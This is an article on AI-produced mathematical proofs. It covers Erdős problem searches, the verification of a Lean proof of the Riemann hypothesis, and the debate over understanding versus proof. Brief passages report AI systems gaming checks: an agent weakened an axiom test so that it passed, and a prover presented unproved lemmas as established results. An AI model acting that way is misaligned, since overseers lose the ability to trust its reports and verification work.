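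Other cases were more embarrassing. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted about problem 333, which he and his collaborator Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved without human help. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

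A kernel can't detect any of this, because it checks old and new theorems in the same way. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. They searched their system's reasoning logs for signs of copying, but concede that this can't rule out that an argument came from the training data.

The best available check on whether a solution is new is a search by people who know the area, helped by AI. For problem 728, a forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one and found nothing. Forum users also asked Carl Pomerance, who had published closely related work in 2015. He replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument, and then wrote a note doing so. The theorem therefore seems to be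 new, but the method was close to one that an expert already had. A search can't prove that no earlier solution exists.

### Two searches through the whole list

Individual successes give no idea of how many attempts failed. Two teams at Google DeepMind reported both.

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran a Gemini-based research agent on all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. The agent wrote its solutions in ordinary prose, and its own checker marked 212 as possibly correct. The team graded 200 of these and found the other 12 too ambiguous to grade.

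Of the 200 solutions, 137 were wrong. Another 50 were valid but did not address the problem Erdős meant, often because the chosen reading made the problem trivial. Only 13 correctly addressed the intended problem. For five of these, the agent had located a published solution, and for four it had found its own solution to a problem that somebody had already solved. The remaining four appeared to be new, though two answered only part of a problem. The team had earlier counted nine new results, but the number fell as people found more of them in the literature.

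Lean would have caught the 137 wrong solutions. It can also settle disagreements among human graders. Five mathematicians read the agent's original solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it, the fifth considered one step too vague, and they still disagreed after discussing it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports a gap in one of its proofs, which ChatGPT had drafted. The authors noticed the gap only after Aristotle had produced a Lean version. When they translated the Lean proof back into prose, they found that Aristotle had already repaired it.

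But Lean would not have helped with the rest. If all 63 valid solutions had come with a Lean proof, 59 of them would still not have been new solutions to the intended problem. That share would probably be lower in a search that uses Lean from the start. Most of the misreadings happened because nobody had told the agent which definitions the website uses, and a Lean statement fixes the definitions in advance.

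*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that combines Gemini with Lean's error messages and can call AlphaProof to fill gaps. In results published in May 2026, the system attempted the 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures and proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

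When the system failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into a lemma that it left unproved. Sometimes it called such a lemma an established result when no such result existed. A busy reader might have accepted either as a proof if it had been written in prose, but in Lean the missing proof was obvious.

| | Gemini agent, December 2025 | AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 problems | 353 Lean statements |
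| Wrong | 137 of 200 graded solutions | None, since Lean rejects invalid proofs |
| Valid, but not for the intended problem | 50 | At least 2, both proved again after correction |
| Already in the literature | 9 | None reported |
| New | 4, including 2 partial | 9 |

The nine proofs cover parts or variants of seven numbered problems, including two parts each of problems 12 and 741, so they do not amount to nine solved problems. The statements proved for problems 26 and 138 are variants of the main question, and Erdős did not pose the variant of problem 26.

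The two misstatements involved the word "density", which describes how large a share of the whole numbers a set contains. For some sets, this share never settles on one value. Among the numbers up to 99, about 91% have an even number of digits, but among those up to 999 only about 9% do, and the share keeps swinging between these values. Mathematicians therefore distinguish a natural density, which exists only if the share settles, from a lower density and an upper density, which always exist. The statements of problems 125 and 741(i) used "density" without specifying which kind. The system first found proofs for natural density. People then decided that Erdős must have meant lower density in problem 125 and upper density in 741(i), and the system proved the corrected versions.

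### The tally and how to read it

In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems breaks down the website's database as of October 17, 2026. Of the 1,221 problems, 576 were resolved and 645 were not. Lean solutions existed for 318 problems, five of which were still listed as unresolved, possibly because nobody had reviewed the solutions yet. Eleven problems were marked as ambiguously worded. The number of solved problems also depends on which labels count as solved. Under the colour scheme that Huschenbeth (2026) described on the Lean forum, it would rise by up to 20, because problems with labels such as "decidable" or "independent of ZFC" would be included.

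The tally of 576 includes problems that people solved, some of them long ago, and does not separate these from AI successes. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding old solutions. At about the same time, Feng and colleagues listed only eight problems that language models had fully solved on their own with a new argument, plus two that they had partly solved.

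Tao has warned that failures rarely get published while successes spread widely. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at the problems, meant to correct for this. In January 2026, the database showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. The two DeepMind searches produced new results at similarly low rates, for 0.6% of the problems in one and 2.5% of the statements in the other.

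Those rates are already out of date. The Formal Conjectures team randomly chose 100 statements listed as open and fixed them as a benchmark. Their initial, modestly funded runs, including one of AlphaProof Nexus, solved none. By autumn 2026, the team had reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved. Thirteen had a formal proof, one followed from another new result, and three had already been settled in the literature. Those three suggest that at least a few percent of the problems on such lists are not open.

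Some results need much less of this caution. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. The conjecture was famous, clearly worded and widely studied, so a misreading or a forgotten solution was unlikely. How much a solution matters is a separate question, and most of the solved problems were far less important than this one.

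### Can AI proofs find faulty wording?

Tao also concluded from problem 124 that AI tools had found a new kind of easy target, problems that a technical flaw in their description makes unexpectedly easy. A Lean certificate for such a problem is genuine, so readers can easily miss that it certifies the flawed version. A headline about it will usually mention only the famous name and how many years the problem was open.

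The maintainers of Formal Conjectures see the same cases more positively. Human readers had overlooked some of these flaws for decades, and a surprisingly easy proof brings them to light. The maintainers therefore run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them, and regularly try to prove and disprove the statements already in the library. When somebody proves an open conjecture, the maintainers inspect its statement by hand. They pass corrections on to Bloom, who adjusts the wording on his website. Writing a statement in Lean can expose a flaw even without a proof. Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by a certain power of any prime. Attempts to formalize it showed that it needed several more conditions, including one that excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by that power of the same prime.

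This reply is partly convincing, but the method catches only flaws that make a problem easy to prove or refute. The team audited another 100 statements, drawn at random from those in the library that were not open problems, and found 14 unfaithful. Three were weaker than intended, and four were impossible to prove. The other seven differed slightly in meaning from the intended problems but were at least as hard, so no suspiciously easy proof would have exposed them.

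Google's Gemini agent correctly solved Problem 75 as the website stated it, and the solution was not trivial. The website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's own papers, but Erdős had misstated it there. The team learned this only when they consulted outside experts.

A Lean proof of an Erdős problem should therefore come with a record of which version it proves and who chose that version. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a registry called Palomar that does part of this. It stores a fixed copy of each formal proof with a readable statement and a prose description. Comparator checks the proof against the formal statement, and a language model compares that statement with the description. Palomar leaves experts to judge whether the result is new.

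## A complete check worked through: the Riemann hypothesis

The wording of the Riemann hypothesis raises few of the doubts that surround the Erdős problems. Mathematicians agree on how to state it, and Mathlib contained a formal version more than two years before anyone had a proof. This makes Levent Alpöge's proof of November 20, 2026 a good case for following every check. The proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

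Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard published a checklist on his Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), for anyone who hears that a theorem was "checked in Lean". Its four questions are whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Buzzard had a recent reason to ask them, because in October OpenAI had released about 290 papers with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem.

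The same questions became the criteria in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the joint statement in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof on November 21.

### The hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s. If the real part of s is greater than 1, its value is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …

This function has exactly one smooth extension to all other complex numbers except s = 1, where it has no finite value. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

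Euler connected the sum to the primes by showing that it equals a product with one factor for each prime. The zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, notes that there are 78,498 primes below one million and that Gauss's estimate is about 78,627. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error of this estimate is less than √x · log x / (8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. At one million, that limit is about 550, and the actual error is 129.

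### The formal statement, term by term

Here is Mathlib's definition, with the conditions on separate lines, arrows (meaning "implies") between them, and comments added after the dashes:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ,
    riemannZeta s = 0 →              -- s is a zero
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →   -- but not a trivial one
    s ≠ 1 →                          -- and not the excluded point
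    s.re = 1 / 2
```

- `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop` gives a name to a proposition without asserting it. Someone who wants to prove it has to produce a term of this type.
- `∀ s : ℂ` means "for every complex number s". The three lines after it are conditions on s.
- `riemannZeta s = 0` restricts the statement to zeros of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` excludes the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 runs through 1, 2, 3, … and the excluded values are −2, −4, −6, … Without this condition, the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2.
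- `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where the zeta function has no value. Lean functions need a value everywhere, and if Mathlib's had been 0 at this point, the hypothesis would have failed for an irrelevant reason. Mathlib's definition in fact gives about −0.98, so the condition makes no difference, but it saves readers from having to find that out.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion. The real part of s is a real number, so Lean reads 1/2 as a real number too and doesn't round it down to 0.

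The conditions remove only the trivial zeros and the number 1, so every zero that Riemann was asking about remains.

That leaves the name `riemannZeta`. Its definition in Mathlib is technical, but an auditor can rely on two theorems that Mathlib proves about it:

```
theorem differentiableAt_riemannZeta {s : ℂ} (hs' : s ≠ 1) :
    DifferentiableAt ℂ riemannZeta s

theorem zeta_eq_tsum_one_div_nat_cpow {s : ℂ} (hs : 1 < s.re) :
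    riemannZeta s = ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℂ) ^ s
```

The first shows that the function is smooth everywhere except possibly at 1, and the second that it equals the infinite sum wherever the real part is above 1. (The sum starts at n = 0, but Lean's conventions make that term 0.) By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so `riemannZeta` must be the right one.

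*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how this part of Mathlib was developed. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard to prove with a faulty definition. Other people were also using the formal statement before the proof appeared. A list of open problems from an American Institute of Mathematics workshop states the hypothesis as `theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry`. The comment above that line instead describes it as a claim about zeros with real part between 0 and 1. The two versions are equivalent because all the zeros outside that strip are trivial.

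Few famous theorems are this easy to audit. Buzzard's example of a harder one is the classification of the finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced it had proved in Lean. The definitions behind that statement run to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the largest set of these definitions.

### Building the archive

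Compiling a proof of this size is difficult in practice. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to make any claims about the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled Alpöge's archive on the day of the announcement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. This rules out missing files and unfinished steps that Lean would report, but little more.

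He also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 files from other libraries that Mathlib needs, with the official copies. They were identical, byte for byte. This check matters because Mathlib defines `RiemannHypothesis`, so a submission with an altered Mathlib could have proved something else under the same name.

The submission's code could also have tampered with the build. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a second build on an isolated machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export.

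These matching builds tie the export to the published source code, which comparator doesn't do when it checks an export from someone else's machine. Malicious code could still produce the same bad export on every machine. But it couldn't interfere with the later checks, because they use only the export, which is plain data.

### The axiom report

The archive has five main theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the others include the corresponding statement for all Dirichlet L-functions. These are variants of the zeta function in which a repeating pattern of coefficients multiplies the terms of the sum. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, gives

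1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …

and helps to count the primes that leave remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. News reports often call this result the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Some mathematicians use that name for much larger families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

All five theorems depend only on the axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Sutherland also searched everything the project loads and found no axiom declared outside Lean's own core. These results rule out a hidden `sorry` and an added assumption.

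The archive uses Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug that Trail of Bits used for its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That bug works only through native evaluation, which would have added an axiom to the report, so the report also rules out its use here.

The Riemann hypothesis theorem is stated as `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. Only its name comes before the colon, so it has no hypotheses that could contain a hidden assumption.

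### Matching the theorem with the statement

Alpöge's archive did not include a challenge file for comparator, so members of the community wrote one that imports only Mathlib. Sutherland exported the challenge himself, and his export was identical to one that another project had published.

Two independent programs, comparator and a comparison mode in the kernel con-leche, compared the challenge with Alpöge's proof. Con-leche reported that the solution justified all five theorems. Both programs confirmed that the archive proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, rather than an easier theorem with the same name.

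The joint statement confirms only the wording of the Riemann hypothesis, not that of the other four theorems. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a second set of checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to a page that shows all five theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they have the intended meaning.

Head Topics reports that Sutherland also tested the formal statement by using the proof to try to derive other claims known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the statement had been subtly too weak, these derivations should have failed.

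### What the kernels found

The remaining doubt is whether the proof exploits a bug in a kernel. The table shows the results Sutherland had recorded by 22:05 UTC on November 20.

| Kernel | What it checked | Result | Run time | Has its own correctness proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Each compiled file | Accepted all 175,187 | Not given | No |
| nanoda | The whole export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | No |
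| con-leche | The whole export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | Yes |
| lean4lean | Each compiled file | Accepted all 175,187 | Not given | Unfinished |
| con-ron, version supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | The whole export | Declined | – | Yes |
| Lean's official kernel | The whole export | Still running | – | No |

Con-ron declined because the version used did not support one kind of inductive type that the proof uses. The con-leche version supplied with Lean declined for the same reason, and Sutherland used a newer one. Lean4lean at first did not finish checking five files because their long calculations exceeded its default step limit, but it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

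The official kernel was slow because it uses only one thread. Nanoda used up to 37 hours of processor time, spread over 80 threads, and con-leche used up to 3.5 hours.

The joint statement of November 21 lists the official kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's run of the official kernel on the full export was still unfinished on November 22. Someone else may have completed such a run earlier, or the statement may have been loosely worded. Sutherland's run could add only a little assurance, because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately and other kernels had accepted the whole export.

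News reports disagree about which kernels are verified. ENTER.CO, for example, says that nanoda and con-leche both come with a proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, but according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the two verified kernels are con-leche and con-ron. Nanoda is instead valuable because other people wrote it separately.

The correctness proof for con-leche and con-ron is relative to set theory, and it also covers the possibility that Lean's rules contain a contradiction. But Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he started looking for a more trustworthy kind of checker in July, after the summer's kernel bugs, and had only just created con-leche when Alpöge's proof appeared. It is reassuring that older kernels without a correctness proof gave the same result.

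Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the probability of something being wrong was "approximately zero". That seems fair, since an error would require many separate failures.

### Who ran the checks

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming agent made by the company whose model found the proof. An AI agent can misreport a result, and in the MIP* = RE project one weakened an axiom test so that it would pass. This would be a serious weakness if the case for Alpöge's proof rested on two summaries written by Claude.

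The evidence is public. Sutherland posted his logs, the exported proof and a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Rubinstein posted his scripts and a dated record that includes the problems he ran into. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, volunteers unconnected to either of them also ran other kernels, including one written in C# and one in Java.

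A sceptical recipient can also repeat the most important part of the check without compiling anything, and a large server rented for an hour is enough to do it. The export is a 7.7 GB download. Sutherland estimates that con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory and, on 64 threads, less than four minutes to check the proof and compare its theorems with the challenge.

### A proof 229 times shorter

On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the more readable one about 300,000.

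Outsiders had already tried to shrink the original. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, while the rest builds the tools for it, many of which Mathlib lacks. Deleting everything unused would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. ITHome reports that Sernau instead unfolded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and reorganized it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, so the new version is partly a different proof, and an error found only in a discarded part could not affect it.

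The compact edition was also much easier to check. It compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 GB of memory, while the original takes 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. The theorems are the same, so the existing challenge file still worked and nobody had to audit a new statement.

Rubinstein ran comparator in its strictest mode on the compact edition. After five hours, it confirmed the five statements, and all six kernels accepted the proof, including con-ron and the official one. He had to run it without comparator's sandbox, which his computing cluster didn't allow, but Sutherland ran the same check in the sandbox and got the same result. By November 26, the full comparator check had succeeded for this shorter proof of the same theorems but was still unfinished for the original.

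### What people understood

Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Daniel Litt said the proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understood it yet, ENTER.CO reports. That included Alpöge, who wrote in his announcement that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it (Mint, 2026). His work with Claude had also produced more than 250,000 pages of prose, which he chose not to publish. The Lean code was hardly more readable, because only one of its files contained comments.

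People soon worked out the general shape of the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three stages:

1. An estimate for certain weighted sums over the primes and their powers up to x. It shows that, over long stretches arbitrarily far along the number line, suitable combinations of these sums stay below x^(1/2 + δ), where δ can be as small as one likes.
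2. An argument from analysis that a zero with real part above 1/2 would be incompatible with this estimate.
3. A symmetry. If s is a non-trivial zero, so is 1 − s, and a zero with real part 0.4 would therefore come with another at 0.6. The second stage has excluded that one, so all the non-trivial zeros must have real part exactly 1/2.

The second and third stages use familiar ideas, and Lean has checked them separately, taking the estimate as an explicit hypothesis. Almost all the difficulty is in the estimate, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory.

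The first attempts to explain the estimate were incomplete. On November 22 Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, that covers only the original hypothesis. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen claims, none of which it fully proves. A reader of the draft would still have had to rely on the Lean proof for those claims.

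Two longer accounts had followed by December 1, one of 1,687 pages and one by Naskręcki of 1,155 pages, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. AI systems had written much of both, and no independent person had reviewed either in full. Critics had raised points about terminology and technical details but had not found a substantive error. Sernau's version had no accompanying paper, and according to its documentation, no mathematician had read it through.

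On November 29 Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to the zeta functions of certain number systems larger than the rational numbers. Its Lean code compiles but depends on three additional axioms, which the company disclosed and described as results from the literature. Until someone has compared those axioms with the published theorems, the extension is less well established than Alpöge's proof, even though a kernel accepted both.

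### The Clay Institute

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof on November 21. The next day, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as "Unsolved", according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The listing followed from the institute's rules and didn't imply that anything was wrong. A solution has to appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years have to pass, and mathematicians have to generally accept it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The rules date from a time when experts checked proofs by reading them, and the waiting period gives them time to find a mistake. Posting Lean files on a personal website doesn't start the waiting period. Even if a journal had published the proof in December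 2026, the institute could not have considered awarding the prize before December 2028.

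## Deciding which proved results matter

The Clay Mathematics Institute published its list of seven prize problems in 2000, so nobody had to ask whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would matter. Most theorems that AI systems prove come without a recommendation like that, and a proof checker can't supply one. Lean's kernel accepts both of these:

```
theorem addition : 2731 + 4468 = 7199 := rfl
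theorem euclid : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ p.Prime :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes
```

The first theorem is a sum that nobody is likely to need. The second is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, stated as the claim that for every n there is a prime at least as large as n. The kernel checks only that each proof has the right type, not whether the theorem matters.

The importance of a theorem depends on what people already know, what they want to find out and what they can do with the result. The code contains none of this information, and the other obvious properties a program could use to rank theorems are poor measures of importance. Proof length is a poor measure because Luke Sernau's team released a version of Alpöge's proof that was 229 times shorter, and this did not change the importance of the Riemann hypothesis. Counting how often other proofs use a theorem would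 rank a + b = b + a far above almost every famous result. Logical content doesn't help either, since any two true statements are logically equivalent.

### The judgments left to people

People have to choose which problems to work on, and once a proof has passed the kernel, they still have to decide whether the result is new, whether it deserves anyone's time, and whether the proof explains why the theorem is true. If the work introduced new definitions, they also have to decide whether those belong in a shared library. A result can do well on one of these points and badly on another, as with the many Erdős solutions that turned out to be new but minor.

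Expert attention has quickly become scarce. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to The Indian Express. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need almost 14 years to read the remaining 719. A Lean proof makes the specialist less likely to spend a week on a false theorem, but it doesn't help them choose which manuscript to read first.

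Whether a proof explains anything is a separate matter from whether the theorem is important. For example, n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One proof checks six cases. The remainder of n³ − n on division by 6 depends only on the remainder of n, and for n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 the values are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6. Another proof factors the expression:

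n³ − n = (n − 1) · n · (n + 1)

The product of three consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 6. One proof checks six cases, one for each remainder the first number can leave when divided by 6. A second proof notes that at least one of the three numbers is even and one is a multiple of 3, so their product is a multiple of 6. The kernel accepts both proofs, but someone who has read the second can easily work out that the product of four consecutive numbers is always a multiple of 24, which is hard to see from the six cases.

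Choosing definitions takes another kind of judgment. A variable can tend to a number, to a number from the left or from the right, or to plus or minus infinity, which makes five cases. If f(x) tends to b as x tends to a, and g(y) tends to c as y tends to b, then g(f(x)) tends to c as x tends to a. A library that treated the cases separately could need 125 versions of this rule, because a, b and c each have five options. The kernel would have accepted all 125, but Mathlib's designers chose a more abstract definition, based on objects called filters, that needs only one.

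### Truth, understanding and what mathematics is for

People who disagree about these judgments often disagree about the purpose of mathematics. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians succeed by helping people think more clearly about mathematics, not by filling a quota of theorems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) quotes this as the classic statement of the view.

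Thurston had learned this partly from experience. In the 1970s he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but wrote them up so densely that few people could follow. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject because they thought he was finishing it off. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought, and many of them joined him.

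DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 argument about social processes concerned correctness, but it also applies to how mathematicians find out which theorems matter. They cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and observed that most were ignored. In their account, the theorems that lasted were the ones that other people used, simplified, generalized and connected with other subjects.

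Tao describes a similar process as a pipeline with five stages. Somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, somebody explains it clearly, the community digests and accepts it, and eventually the result becomes part of the standard theory that students learn. AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the others, so Tao expects a growing backlog of verified proofs that nobody has explained.

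He also applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. As long as famous problems required new ideas, the number of solved problems was a reasonable proxy for progress in understanding. An AI company that targets this number can raise it without improving understanding much.

Tao therefore suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete as a contribution, even if it has been formally verified. By this rule the Riemann proof was incomplete in late November 2026, although there was no serious doubt that the theorem was true.

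Tao wrote that essay in August. For years he had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics, and a few months earlier he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. By October 9 he was much more critical. The Indian Express reports that he told an audience at Caltech that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone would do mathematics lasting damage. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but are not the destination. If an automated tool solves a problem too quickly, people may never make the failed attempts and partial advances that would have taught them more than the solution.

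### Two declarations and their critics

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out on June 2, before the most famous AI proofs. A working group of sixteen people wrote it after a conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. One value the group wants to preserve is judging work by "shared standards of depth, difficulty, and significance". The group fears that researchers will start choosing questions because AI can handle them rather than because experts consider them important. It also objects to companies announcing results in press releases, often without the information others need to assess them.

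The working group recommends that results still go through peer review, and suggests that journals might require a human description of the central arguments in an automated proof. It also says companies are so interested in mathematics because software can check formal proofs without human help, which gives developers almost unlimited feedback for training. Developers have no comparable feedback on whether a result is significant.

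Twenty-five Fields medallists published a shorter and angrier statement on September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Tao (2026), one of the medallists, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies damage mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. A proof normally goes through a long process of talks, discussions and simplifications before students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a faster and faster supply of true-or-false verdicts will overwhelm that process. They still think AI could help with genuine study. More than 7,000 other people signed the statement within a week.

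Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the most direct reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he sees verified AI proofs as another tool for mathematicians, who have always used theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood. People can work out afterwards what a proof means and whether it was worth understanding. He adds that if mathematics is about what is true whether or not anyone understands it, a confirmed truth has value on its own.

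Nguyen works for one of the companies concerned, but some examples support his view. In 1990 Eric Bach showed that running a quick test for every base up to 2(log n)² is enough to determine whether an odd number n is prime. For a 100-digit number, that is at most about 106,000 tests. Bach had to assume the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which Alpöge's proof also covers. His result therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption, whether or not anyone understands the new proof.

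Craig Larson, who has written software that generates conjectures, makes a more practical argument in *Craig Larson's Email to Jeremy Avigad (Feb. 15, 2022)*. He tells Avigad, a logician, that society supports mathematics because it has been useful to the predictive sciences. He doubts that schools would teach it to everyone if it offered only conceptual understanding.

But usefulness isn't clearly an argument for unexplained proofs. Tao argues that many applications become feasible only after people have fully digested the underlying theory. He also points out that AI systems learned their mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries reworking.

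M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medallists about understanding but is unimpressed by the declaration. He finds it naive to complain that corporations have commercial goals. Universities have long judged researchers by their lists of papers, so mathematicians themselves created the incentive to maximize output. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to call for changing it.

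Some leading mathematicians also care a great deal about solving problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and is not among the 25 signatories, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). At the other extreme, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its real product.

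Nguyen and the medallists mostly agree that understanding matters, and mainly disagree about whether it will follow once the proofs exist. The first evidence from the Riemann hypothesis mildly supports Nguyen, since people had a rough outline of the argument within days. However, the Riemann hypothesis attracts more volunteers than any ordinary theorem. Explanations are much less likely to follow for the 719 manuscripts in OpenAI's collection, and the medallists' worry about mass production seems more justified there.

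### The Navier–Stokes race

The announcements of September 2026 show what can happen to people already working on a problem when a laboratory decides to solve it. The Clay problem on the Navier–Stokes equations is to determine whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In two of the four official versions, the solver may apply a smooth outside force to the fluid.

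Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains how Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had found an unusual way to use such forces. They combine infinitely many flows, none of which blows up on its own, into a cascade that does. By 2023 they could do this for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. But the total force on all the flows was too rough to meet the conditions of the Clay problem.

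Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI to try to make the force smooth. Alpöge did this in his spare time, not for his employer, Anthropic. By August 22 they had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations, and they planned to spend more time on a readable paper.

OpenAI began its own attempt ten days later. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff heard a rumour on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved. They also had a new model that was doing unusually well on benchmarks, so they tried it on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 AI agents solved the version of the Euler problem with no outside force in about 50 hours. The company then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about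 10,000 agents had a proof by September 5.

Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's results just before midnight on September 7, and OpenAI announced its proof the next morning. Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, put the computing cost at several million dollars. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, the company said at a news conference that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

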